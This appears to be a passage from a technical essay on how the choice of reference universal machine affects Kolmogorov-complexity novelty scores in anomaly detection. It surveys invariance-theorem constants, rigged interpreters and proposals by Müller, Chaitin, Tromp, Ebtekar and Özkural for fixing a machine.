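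Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter described a worse effect in 2015. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions. One of their "bad universal priors" gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows the policy as long as it still brings some reward, so it never collects the evidence that this prediction is wrong. A detector that only observes is better off, since it doesn't have to act to receive data that can contradict a bad prior.

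### Hiding an anomaly

Making a simple string look complex is much cheaper. Take a simple string x and a number k, and define V by two rules:

V(1p) = U(p), except that V never halts if U(p) = x;
V(0…01p) = U(p), with k zeros before the 1.

V never halts on any other program. It is still universal, because it runs any program of U after a prefix of k + 1 bits. The shortest program for x is k + 1 bits longer on V than on U, and the shortest program for every other string is one bit longer.

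Let x be the thousand zeros that the noisy sensor sends when it breaks, and let k be 1,000. This record scores nearly 1,000 bits on U but below zero on V, so with V the detector treats the breakdown as normal.

Describing V to U takes about K(x) + K(k) bits, plus a constant for some fixed instructions. Here both x and k are very simple, so a thousand-bit distortion takes only a few dozen bits beyond the instructions. Müller's sign of an unnatural machine is that it is hard for other machines to emulate, so this test misses V. But by the theorem, any interpreter that runs U's programs on V must have at least k + 1 bits, because K_V(x) − K_U(x) = k + 1. An inspector therefore has to check the interpreters in both directions.

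The penalty k can be far larger than the length of its description. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 55-bit program, in the minimal programming language of that name, that prints exactly 65,536 ones. It builds this number as a tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)). Adding another two to the tower takes four more bits in Tromp's encoding and raises the number to 2^65,536. A designer can set k to such a number.

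Gács observes in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that limiting the size of the machines' instruction tables also limits the constants between them. Only finitely many machines have tables of a given size, so one of the constants must be the largest. This limit is not very reassuring, because small tables can encode enormous values of k, which makes the largest constant grow faster than any computable function of the table size.

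Hiding a single string is fragile. If the engineer scores two seconds together, a broken sensor produces 2,000 zeros, and V flags this different string. But the designer can replace x with a rule. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) considers a machine built to print all-zero strings much less often than others, which would make a string of zeros the most complex of its length. If the machine is strictly universal, this can hold only up to some length, because the penalty is bounded and the complexity of random strings is not. The designer sets that length by choosing k. A dishonest employee could likewise exclude every record that contains a certain account number, using a rule only slightly longer in bits than the number itself.

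Tests on normal data would not expose any of this. Every record outside the rule has a description just one bit longer on V than on U, so the scores look right. The false-alarm bound holds on V, as it does on every machine, so an audit of false alarms would not reveal a problem either. The choice of machine determines which anomalies the detector catches.

If the bank has a second machine that it trusts, it can undo the hiding by combining the two, with the first bit of each program selecting the machine that runs the rest. The shortest program for any string is then at most one bit longer than on the better of the two machines. Combining them does not remove favours like the one for s, because the combined machine keeps the short programs of both. Those favours do less harm, since the false-alarm bound limits them.

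A designer can also make one string simpler and another more complex at the same time. If both adjustments are large compared with the description of the hidden string, this reverses the order of two scores that differ by almost |u| + |v|, so the condition for a safe ranking cannot be relaxed much.

### Interpreters that people have written

All these machines are rigged. For machines that are not, people often cite Kolmogorov's remark that reasonable choices should differ by only hundreds of bits. He offered no calculation for this figure. He was thinking of long texts, and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is defined "with what amounts to uniqueness". In experiments at Moscow State University, people guessed how literary texts continued, which gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter. A novel of about three million letters would then have a complexity of up to about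 three or four million bits, and a few hundred bits would be around a hundredth of one per cent of that.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, quote his remark in a dialogue with an imaginary student. The student suggests reading the constant as the length of a Lisp program that interprets the other language. The student also finds it funny that complexity is an integer defined only up to a constant. The reply is that many mathematical statements make sense only in the limit. That may satisfy a mathematician, but it doesn't justify an alarm about a single payment, because such an alarm is not a statement about a limit.

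Kolmogorov's remark depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Even the way a machine encodes program numbers can change the constant enormously. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's proof of the invariance theorem uses a machine that selects program number e by reading e zeros and then a 1. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, number the programs of a small language called IMP2, and a five-line program that computes 5! has a number with 90 decimal digits. Their code uses about two bits per binary digit of the program number, so selecting this program takes about 600 bits. With Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's code, it would take at least 10^89 bits, although the theorem holds for both codes.

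Tromp's language, binary lambda calculus, is about as economical as a universal language gets. An interpreter for it, written in the language itself, takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes. This shows how little space the rules of such a language take, but it does not measure a distance between two machines, because a machine needs no interpreter for its own programs. Tromp also wrote an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, in a byte-based version of his own language. He left an interpreter for his language in Brainfuck as an exercise, so he gives a figure for only one direction.

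Even within a family of languages, design choices can change a program's length enough to matter for a 20-bit threshold. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006) also gives a binary code for combinatory logic, which builds every program from a few basic operations. *Combinator Golf* uses a different set of basic operations, six in all, and reports a self-interpreter of 236 bits, compared with Tromp's 263. The 27-bit difference comes from the choice of basic operations and their codewords.

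Differences in program length between ordinary languages also vary from item to item. Tromp's program for the prime numbers takes 167 bits, and he compares it with a Haskell program of 23 characters, or 184 bits. For 65,536 ones, Tromp's program takes 55 bits and the Haskell program takes 11 characters, or 88 bits. The gap is 17 bits for the primes and 33 for the ones. These are the lengths of known programs, and shorter ones may exist.

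Gregory Chaitin wanted to replace the theory's unknown constants with numbers. In his 1995 lecture *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, he recalls a conversation with the physicist Carlton Caves, who wanted to use program length as a measure of entropy. Caves imagined a chamber of gas and a string of about 10^23 bits recording whether each molecule is in the left or right half. Someone might pick a machine whose constant is larger than even 10^23 bits. Chaitin therefore fixed one machine, which reads an expression in his own dialect of Lisp followed by raw bits, and measured the programs in his proofs. One of them combines a program for x and a program for y into a program for the pair. For all he had known, he says, the constant in that theorem could have been 10^99. It is 140, because the combining program takes 20 characters of 7 bits each.

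Chaitin then redesigned his Lisp to make it easier to read, with long names, built-in arithmetic and 8 bits per character. His 1996 lecture *An Invitation to Algorithmic Information Theory* and his course *The Limits of Mathematics* give the new constants. The course's figure of 432 apparently refers to the pair theorem. The other theorem in the table limits how many binary digits of the machine's halting probability a system of axioms can determine. The halting probability is the chance that the machine halts when coin tosses supply its program.

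| Constant in Chaitin's theorem on | First dialect, in bits | Later dialect, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| pairs of objects | 140 | 432 |
| digits of the halting probability | 7,581 | 15,328 |

The same author proved the same theorems in two versions of the same language and got constants that differ by 292 bits in one case and 7,747 in the other. Neither program is necessarily the shortest possible, and Chaitin mentions a harder-to-read version of the course with much smaller constants. Still, an expert wrote these programs with their length in mind.

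Halting probabilities also show how differently two reasonable machines distribute their weight. On Chaitin's first machine, the first seven binary digits of the halting probability are all 1s, so a random program halts more than 99 per cent of the time. On Tromp's prefix machine, the first three digits are 0s, so the probability is at most one in eight.

Interpreters between everyday languages are longer still. Chaitin's interpreter for his Lisp took 300 lines of Mathematica, 750 lines of Java or a thousand lines of C. At about 30 characters a line, the Java version has around 180,000 bits, though a programmer who cared only about length could shorten it a lot. Kolmogorov's figure of hundreds of bits seems about right for minimal languages such as Tromp's, but too optimistic as a guarantee for the languages engineers use.

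### Running every small machine

An interpreter's length gives only an upper bound on how much two machines can disagree. The actual disagreement can be measured by running all their short programs and comparing the results. Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano developed a method of this kind, which uses the coding theorem in reverse. They ran every Turing machine with a given small number of states, counted how often each string appeared as output, and took −log₂ of its share of all outputs as its complexity.

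Zenil and Delahaye compared Turing machines with other simple systems, such as cellular automata, in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. The systems tended to agree on which strings are common, and they produced simple strings more often than complex ones. This suggested that simple models of computation converge early to a "natural" distribution, whatever the theorem allows. If that were true in general, there would be much less reason to worry about the choice of reference machine.

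Leyva-Acosta and colleagues tested the idea with IMP2, which looks more like an ordinary programming language. They proved that IMP2 is universal in the strict sense, which is only a conjecture for the earlier machines. They ran every program of up to 40 bits, which took about 52 hours on a desktop computer.

| | IMP2, up to 40 bits | Turing machines, 4 states | Turing machines, 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
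| Programs or machines | 2.2 trillion | 11 billion | 26.6 trillion |
| Different strings produced | 145 | 1,832 | 99,608 |
| Longest string, in bits | 7 | 16 | 49 |
| All strings produced up to this length | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Leyva-Acosta and colleagues found that the agreement between IMP2 and the Turing machines varied widely with the range of strings compared. They conclude that the method is sensitive to the reference machine, even when that machine is reasonable, and that some languages may need many more programs before their frequencies settle. Within IMP2, a string's frequency correlated strongly with the length of its shortest known program. This supports the method as an estimate of complexity on one machine, but it doesn't show that different machines agree.

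Neither the early agreement nor the later disagreement is much help in judging whether a payment record of a few hundred bits is novel, because the strings compared are far shorter. The comparison with IMP2 covers at most 145 strings, none longer than seven bits. Under a fair coin, a seven-bit record has a code length of 7 bits, so it could not reach a 20-bit threshold on any machine. Even the largest table is complete only up to 12 bits. Extending it much further is hard because the number of programs to run roughly doubles with each extra bit of program length.

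### Alarms that survive a change of machine

For a detector with a 20-bit threshold, only one of the two interpreters affects whether an alarm on U guarantees an alarm on V. Moving from U to V lowers a score by at most |u|, so an item that scores at least 20 + |u| bits on U also raises an alarm on V. For example, Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter is 829 bits long, so an anomaly that scores 849 bits on a Brainfuck machine must score at least 20 on Tromp's machine.

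Whether an anomaly can score that much depends mainly on how long the record is. The table compares several kinds of data with Tromp's 829 bits and with the rough estimate of 180,000 bits for Chaitin's Lisp in Java.

| Data | Length in bits | 829 bits, relative to the data | 180,000 bits, relative to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login record of 100 bytes | 800 | slightly more than the record | 225 times the record |
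| CIFAR-10 image, uncompressed | 24,576 | 3.4% | 7.3 times the image |
| *War and Peace*, at one bit per letter | about 3 million | 0.03% | 6% |
| Output of a random-number generator | 8 million | 0.01% | 2.3% |

The random-number generator's output scores nearly eight million bits under a fair coin, so the verdict holds with either interpreter. A single-colour image also has a large margin if P treats every pixel as independent and random, but guaranteeing that verdict would require an interpreter much shorter than the one in Java. A login record can hardly score more than 800 bits, and a change of machine could in principle erase them all, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its verdict with either interpreter.

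Actual gaps are probably much smaller than these limits. A program that uses few features of its language can often be translated directly, without an interpreter for the whole language. The known Haskell and lambda calculus programs for the same task differed by only tens of bits, though that is enough to move a score across a threshold of 20.

The theorem gives even less protection to items that look normal. A low score on U can rise by up to |v| bits on V, and an interpreter between two real programming languages, such as Tromp's for Brainfuck, is usually far longer than 20 bits. The false-alarm bound protects normal records instead. If a record comes from P, each machine chosen in advance has a chance of at most one in a million of flagging it, so ten such machines will all pass it with a probability of at least 99.999 per cent. Verdicts from machines chosen in advance will therefore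 rarely differ on normal data, and will differ mostly on anomalies that save tens or hundreds of bits.

More data can settle some of these cases. Suppose a fault makes each record 10 bits simpler than expected under P, which is too little for any single record to reach the threshold. If the engineer scores the records together, the savings add up while the interpreter counts only once. Guaranteeing an alarm on the other machine then takes 85 faulty records with an interpreter of 829 bits, and 18,002 with one of 180,000 bits. This works for a sensor that stays broken, but not for a thief who uses a stolen card once, because that leaves only one record.

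## Attempts to single out a reference machine

If two reference machines give different measures of novelty for a single stolen-card payment, the bank needs a reason to trust one machine over the other. Researchers have proposed several such reasons.

### Simple by what measure?

The obvious choice of reference machine is a simple one, with a few plain instructions and nothing built in for particular strings. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists identifying "natural" Turing machines among the field's unsolved problems.

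Choosing the simplest machine requires a way to measure a machine's simplicity. If the measure is the length of the machine's shortest interpreter, that interpreter has to run on some machine, so we still have to choose one. Every universal machine is the simplest when the interpreters run on that machine, because it needs zero bits to run its own programs. This is true even of a machine with a million random bits built in.

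Counting the states and symbols of a Turing machine avoids the circularity, but someone who prefers lambda calculus would count something else. Even within combinatory logic, two sensible sets of basic operations gave self-interpreters whose lengths differ by 27 bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that agreeing on a natural machine is equivalent to agreeing on a natural encoding of the data. This fits the earlier result that re-encoding the data amounts to changing the machine. The treatise grants that encodings may seem easier to judge, but says that "the core problem remains". People probably have firmer intuitions about file formats than about Turing machines, but an example in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that they can still find two encodings equally natural.

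A closed box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code states first whether the object is a vegetable or a fruit, and then, if it is a fruit, which one. The carrot has the codeword 0, the apple 10 and the orange 11, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another code has a three-letter alphabet with one letter for each object, which makes all three probabilities 1/3. Now suppose that boxes normally contain a carrot 40 per cent of the time and an apple or an orange 30 per cent of the time each. The table gives the novelty score log₂(Q/P) with each code as the background Q:

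| Background code | Score of a carrot | Score of an apple or an orange |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit or vegetable first | 0.32 | −0.26 |
| One letter for each object | −0.26 | 0.15 |

The carrot is the most novel object with one code and the least novel with the other, although neither code looks contrived.

Sunehag and Hutter use the example to explain an assumption behind Solomonoff's predictor. They derive the predictor from four principles. One of these, indifference, requires that the initial choice between programs depend only on what is at stake and on the programs' lengths. Since the reference machine determines which programs have equal length, indifference gives no basis for choosing the machine. To narrow the choice, they allow only universal representations. A universal representation gives every outcome at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other computable representation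 gives it, but the size of that fraction depends on the pair of representations.

### Weights from a random walk

Müller hoped to avoid the circularity by giving each universal machine a weight, which would be lower the harder the machine is for the other machines to emulate. The probability of a string would then be the weighted average of its probabilities on the individual machines.

The weights were to come from a random walk:

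1. Start at any universal machine and feed it one bit. From then on, it treats the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would treat a whole program. The walk moves to that other machine.
2. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is still universal. If both do, toss a coin to choose between them. If only one does, use that bit.
3. Repeat. If the chance of finding the walk at each machine settles down in the long run, these chances are the weights.

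A rigged machine might print a particular string of a million random bits when given the program 0. The walk moves from this machine straight to a natural one, because a 1 leads there and a 0 leads to a machine that is no longer universal. Returning requires about a million particular bits in a row, so the natural machine should end up with far more weight.

The chances don't converge to usable weights. Müller proves this with an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all 0s, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine U from then on. Otherwise, it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the series is universal, since a block of 0s makes it behave like U.

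The walk leaves the series with probability 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃. By M₂₀, the probability is about one in a million. The chance that a walk starting at M₁ never leaves is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289.

Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series leads mostly to slightly modified copies of itself. Since the walk can reach M₁ from any universal machine, the probability that the walk is at any given machine tends to zero. Every machine would have a weight of zero, so no average is possible.

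### Renaming the strings

A second, more revealing proof in the same paper uses computable rules that rearrange the strings without losing any, such as flipping every bit. Applying such a rule to the output of every machine does not disturb the walk, because if one machine leads to another, the rearranged version of the first leads to the rearranged version of the second. The set of all universal machines contains both versions of each, so the weights would have to give any string the same probability as its rearranged counterpart. For any two strings, some rule takes one to the other, so all strings would have the same probability, which could only be zero because there are infinitely many strings.

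An average that treats all machines equally therefore has no preference for simple strings. Even for records of one fixed length, where equal probabilities are possible, it would be useless as a detector's background because the score would depend only on how improbable a record is under P. The noisy sensor that breaks and sends only zeros would again look normal.

Smaller sets of machines can have stable weights that do not depend on where the walk starts. Müller's example fixes a universal machine U and a string u, say of 10 bits, and admits only machines that reset and behave like U whenever u appears in their input. Because u recurs in random input, the walk keeps returning to U, which receives a weight of at least 2^(−10), or 1/1,024.

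Averaging over such a set has some advantages. If the set contains a version of each machine with all output bits flipped, the average gives 10111 and 01000 the same probability, even if individual machines favour one of them. Averaging also makes it difficult to hide an anomaly. Every string gets at least 1/1,024 of the probability corresponding to its shortest program on the home machine, so no rigged machine in the set can make a string look more than 10 bits more complex than it is on the home machine.

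The limits on the weight of machines that favour particular strings are weaker. If one machine can emulate a second with an interpreter of k bits, the first machine's weight is at most 2^k times the second's. The machine that prints s can emulate the natural machine with one bit, so this bound alone would still allow it twice the natural machine's weight.

However, the weights depend on the choice of U and u. Müller also proves that no set with stable weights can be the only one. Applying a rearranging rule to the output of every machine in the set produces a set that also has stable weights, and for many rules this set differs from the original. If the rule swaps a string of zeros with an irregular string, the two strings also swap probabilities.

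Suppose a physicist wants to know the complexity of the state of a gas. The physicist has to write the state as a string, and can list either the molecules' positions or their velocities first. Each format is a computable renaming of the other, and nothing about the gas makes one of them correct. Any method that singled out one machine would also have to single out one format. Müller's main conclusion is therefore that all attempts to remove the constants must fail.

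He has proved that the walk gives no weights on the set of all universal machines and that no smaller set is unique. He only argues for the general conclusion, which he introduces with "we think". The argument is convincing for any criterion that depends only on how machines emulate one another, because renaming the outputs leaves those relations unchanged. It does not rule out a criterion that uses other information, such as a preferred file format or the physical size of the machine. Nor does it show that the remaining ambiguity is large. For example, a short program can convert a list that starts with positions into one that starts with velocities. Its length is negligible for 10^23 molecules, but may not be for a login record and a 20-bit threshold.

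### Averaging over every machine

If no procedure supplies the weights, one can still choose some and average. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* studies the prior obtained by giving each universal machine a positive weight and taking the weighted sum of the machines' own priors. No program can decide in general whether a machine is universal, so nobody can list the universal machines and no others. But the paper shows that including other machines in the list leads to exactly the same class of priors.

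That class is the familiar class of universal priors. An average over all machines is an ordinary universal prior, which some single machine would also give. This half of the proof mostly consists of multiplying and adding weights. For example, if a machine has weight 1/4 and its prior gives some model weight 1/8, that machine contributes 1/32 to the model's weight in the average.

The other half is worse news for the proposal. Let R be any universal prior, however badly rigged, and let A be any average over all machines. R is a mixture of every model that a program can approximate from below, and A is one of those models, so R already contains a little of A. Say its share is more than a thousandth. Remove a thousandth of A from R and scale up the rest to get R′, which is again a universal prior. Then

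R = 0.999 R′ + 0.001 A.

R is therefore itself an average over all machines, with nearly all the weight on R′.

So averaging excludes nothing, and the result depends entirely on the weights. Suppose a string has a complexity of 1,000 bits on one machine and 10 bits on another. If the two machines have equal weight, the average gives the string a code length of about 11 bits. If the second machine has a weight of only 2^(−500), the code length rises to about 510 bits. The paper presents its theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's problem, in the sense that the weights in a class of machines with desirable properties must not be arbitrary.

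The paper also describes how to learn the weights from data. After each observed sequence, one multiplies each machine's weight by the probability its prior gave to the sequence. If the machine that matches the true source starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), not knowing which machine it is adds at most 1,000 bits to the code length of the entire dataset, or a thousandth of a bit per record if there are a million records.

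This would be a poor way to learn the background, though an excellent way to learn P, because training on normal records would make the average resemble P. The difference between the two code lengths, on which the detector relies, would then shrink. To learn weights for a background, the bank would need a large collection of anomalies, and with such a collection it would have little need for a novelty detector.

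### A machine that everyone shares

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a machine instead of trying to discover the right one. They call it a "Schelling point", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option people converge on without discussing it. Whatever a particular person or organisation knows goes into a separate file that programs can read, and the file's length does not count towards the description length.

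The length of a description depends on what the machine or reader already has. For example, a program that outputs the text of *Hamlet* can contain the whole play, or a compressed version if the machine already has the decompression software. If the machine has internet access, a one-line download command is enough. A reader who has memorised the play needs only its title.

The proposal deals with the constants by allowing the file to contain interpreters as well. Suppose the file starts with interpreters for Lisp, Python and Java. To use one of these languages, a program on the shared machine needs only the language's number and a fixed instruction to look it up. The paper's code for numbers uses one bit for 1, three bits each for 2 and 3, and 19 bits for 1,000. By comparison, the rough estimate for Chaitin's Lisp interpreter in Java was 180,000 bits.

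If an anomaly scores 100 bits on the Python machine, its score on the shared machine will therefore be at least 97 bits minus the length of the fixed instruction. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend choosing a shared machine that keeps such instructions short, and they say that "the specific choice of U matters little" after that.

This seems the most practical of the proposals, and it is presented only as a convention. Like the combination of two machines, it protects against hidden anomalies but not against favours, so people still have to agree on the list. If a software supplier gets a rigged machine into third place, the strings it favours become simple for everyone, because their descriptions need only three bits and the fixed instruction more than they would on the rigged machine itself.

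The file must also be older than the records. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as a fixed snapshot of everything available. If the bank saved each payment to the file before scoring it, a program could print the payment by giving its location in the file, and ordinary payments would look suspiciously simple. Even with an old snapshot, a payment that repeats an earlier one has a short description, so P must allow for routine repetition, such as monthly rent.

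### The universe as the machine

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using physics to choose the reference machine, by taking the universe as that machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. A volume in physical units is the kind of outside information that Müller's random walk lacked.

Özkural uses this definition to answer Panu Raatikainen, who argued that no way of representing the computable functions has a special status, since one can number them in any order. Özkural replies that a machine with a shuffled numbering has to store the shuffle, which takes up space, and an infinite random shuffle would not fit into the observable universe. Similarly, building a million random bits into a machine would make it larger. A designer could not hide such an anomaly, because the definition considers every machine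 that could exist, including smaller ones without it.

Turning volumes into probabilities is harder. Özkural gives a machine of volume V a weight proportional to e^(−λV), and suggests measuring V in Planck units, which are derived from physical constants. According to the paper, λ = 1 would be the unbiased choice, though a smaller value may be preferable for physical reasons.

A cubic nanometre contains about 2.4 × 10^77 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, a message that needs a machine one cubic nanometre larger would have a code length about 3.4 × 10^77 bits longer, which makes a 20-bit threshold absurd. A much smaller λ could make each cubic nanometre add one bit. But the choice of λ sets the scale of every score, and the proposal gives no basis for choosing it.

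Volume is also only one of the paper's seven measures. The other six use either energy or action, which is energy multiplied by time, and count what is needed to compute and send the message, to build the machine, or to do both. These measures need not rank messages in the same order. For example, a small machine might calculate the digits of π through a long computation, while a larger one reads them from memory and uses less energy.

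Someone must also choose an encoding. Özkural imagines a machine that emits photons, with a different frequency for each symbol. Using it requires deciding which frequency stands for which symbol and, more importantly, how to write a card payment as a sequence of symbols. Müller's argument about renaming applies to these choices as much as to the format for the gas.

Özkural acknowledges that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible, and that science has no complete description of how it computes. For problems on a human scale, the paper adds a memory bank of prior knowledge and measures complexity given its contents. In card fraud detection, nearly all the useful information would be in the memory bank, so the results would depend mainly on the choices of whoever filled it.

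### Prior knowledge

Solomonoff came to regard this dependence as a strength. According to Özkural, he found an objective universal machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he considered subjectivity desirable and necessary in the theory. In this view, choosing a reference machine is like choosing a prior. People who know a subject well have short names for the patterns that matter in it, and their machine should include those names.

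This makes sense for a novelty detector. Suppose investigators know that thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny payment to a charity, and they add a short name for this pattern to their language. Such a payment might have a code length of 30 bits under P. If the name cuts its shortest description from 25 bits to 9, its score rises from 5 to 21, enough to cross a 20-bit threshold. The false-alarm bound still holds if the investigators add the name before the payments arrive. Another bank, whose investigators know other tricks, would catch other thieves. The banks could explain why their scores differ, but the scores would still depend on who does the measuring.

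*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests that if the record to be predicted follows a text containing all of science, this prior knowledge makes the whole string so long that the choice of machine should hardly affect the prediction. But all of science followed by one payment is still a finite string, so the earlier limits on convergence apply. Someone has to choose the machine first, its predictions may be far off for rare events, and Neth's dilemma arises as soon as the predictor has to be computable.

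The treatise describes supplying background knowledge either as extra input that programs may consult or as the earlier part of the sequence that the predictor continues. It calls these two methods nearly equivalent in theory, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that they can give very different predictions.

Suppose the knowledge consists of n zeros. If they are the earlier part of the sequence, the probability that a 1 comes next tends to zero as n grows, so the surprise of a 1 grows without limit. If the predictor instead starts afresh with the zeros as extra input, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive number, because a short program can ignore the input and print a 1. The surprise of a 1 is then bounded, however large n is.

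A detector that scores surprise should therefore treat past data as the start of the sequence. Extra input suits a background code better, because that code has to keep short descriptions for departures from the routine. The randomness deficiency already works this way, with a description of P as the machine's extra input.

### Doing without a universal machine

Vladimir Vovk's *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness* avoids the unspecified constants by giving up the universal machine. It replaces statements about one universal test with statements about classes of tests, and every constant in those statements has a definite value.

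The relation between Martin-Löf's tests and Levin's, which the algorithmic theory gives only up to an unknown constant, shows what this involves. To avoid the constant, take any particular test whose score reaches m with a probability of at most 2^(−m) under P. Write p for 2^(−m). A formula that Vovk and Wang use in their work on e-values converts the score into

E = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

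E is a valid e-value. The table shows how much evidence the conversion loses:

| Original score m, in bits | log₂ E | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 87.8 | 12.2 |

At 100 bits, the loss is close to the 13 bits in the algorithmic result, but it includes no unspecified constant, and an engineer can calculate it without referring to a machine.

Vovk still uses the algorithmic theory, and his 2026 paper on objects that have no simple model relies on a universal machine. To build a detector from a universal test, an engineer has to fix only P and a reference machine in advance. The test then covers every test that a program can approximate from below, but with an unknown loss for each. In the non-algorithmic approach, the engineer has to write down the individual tests and their weights. The loss is then known, and for an equal average of 1,024 tests it is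 at most 10 bits.

The engineer gives up the guarantee for patterns that nobody thought of. Suppose a broken connection makes ten sensors send the same number, and none of the 1,024 tests compares sensors. The average will miss the fault however long it lasts. A universal test would detect it on any reference machine once there were enough repeated readings to outweigh the constant.
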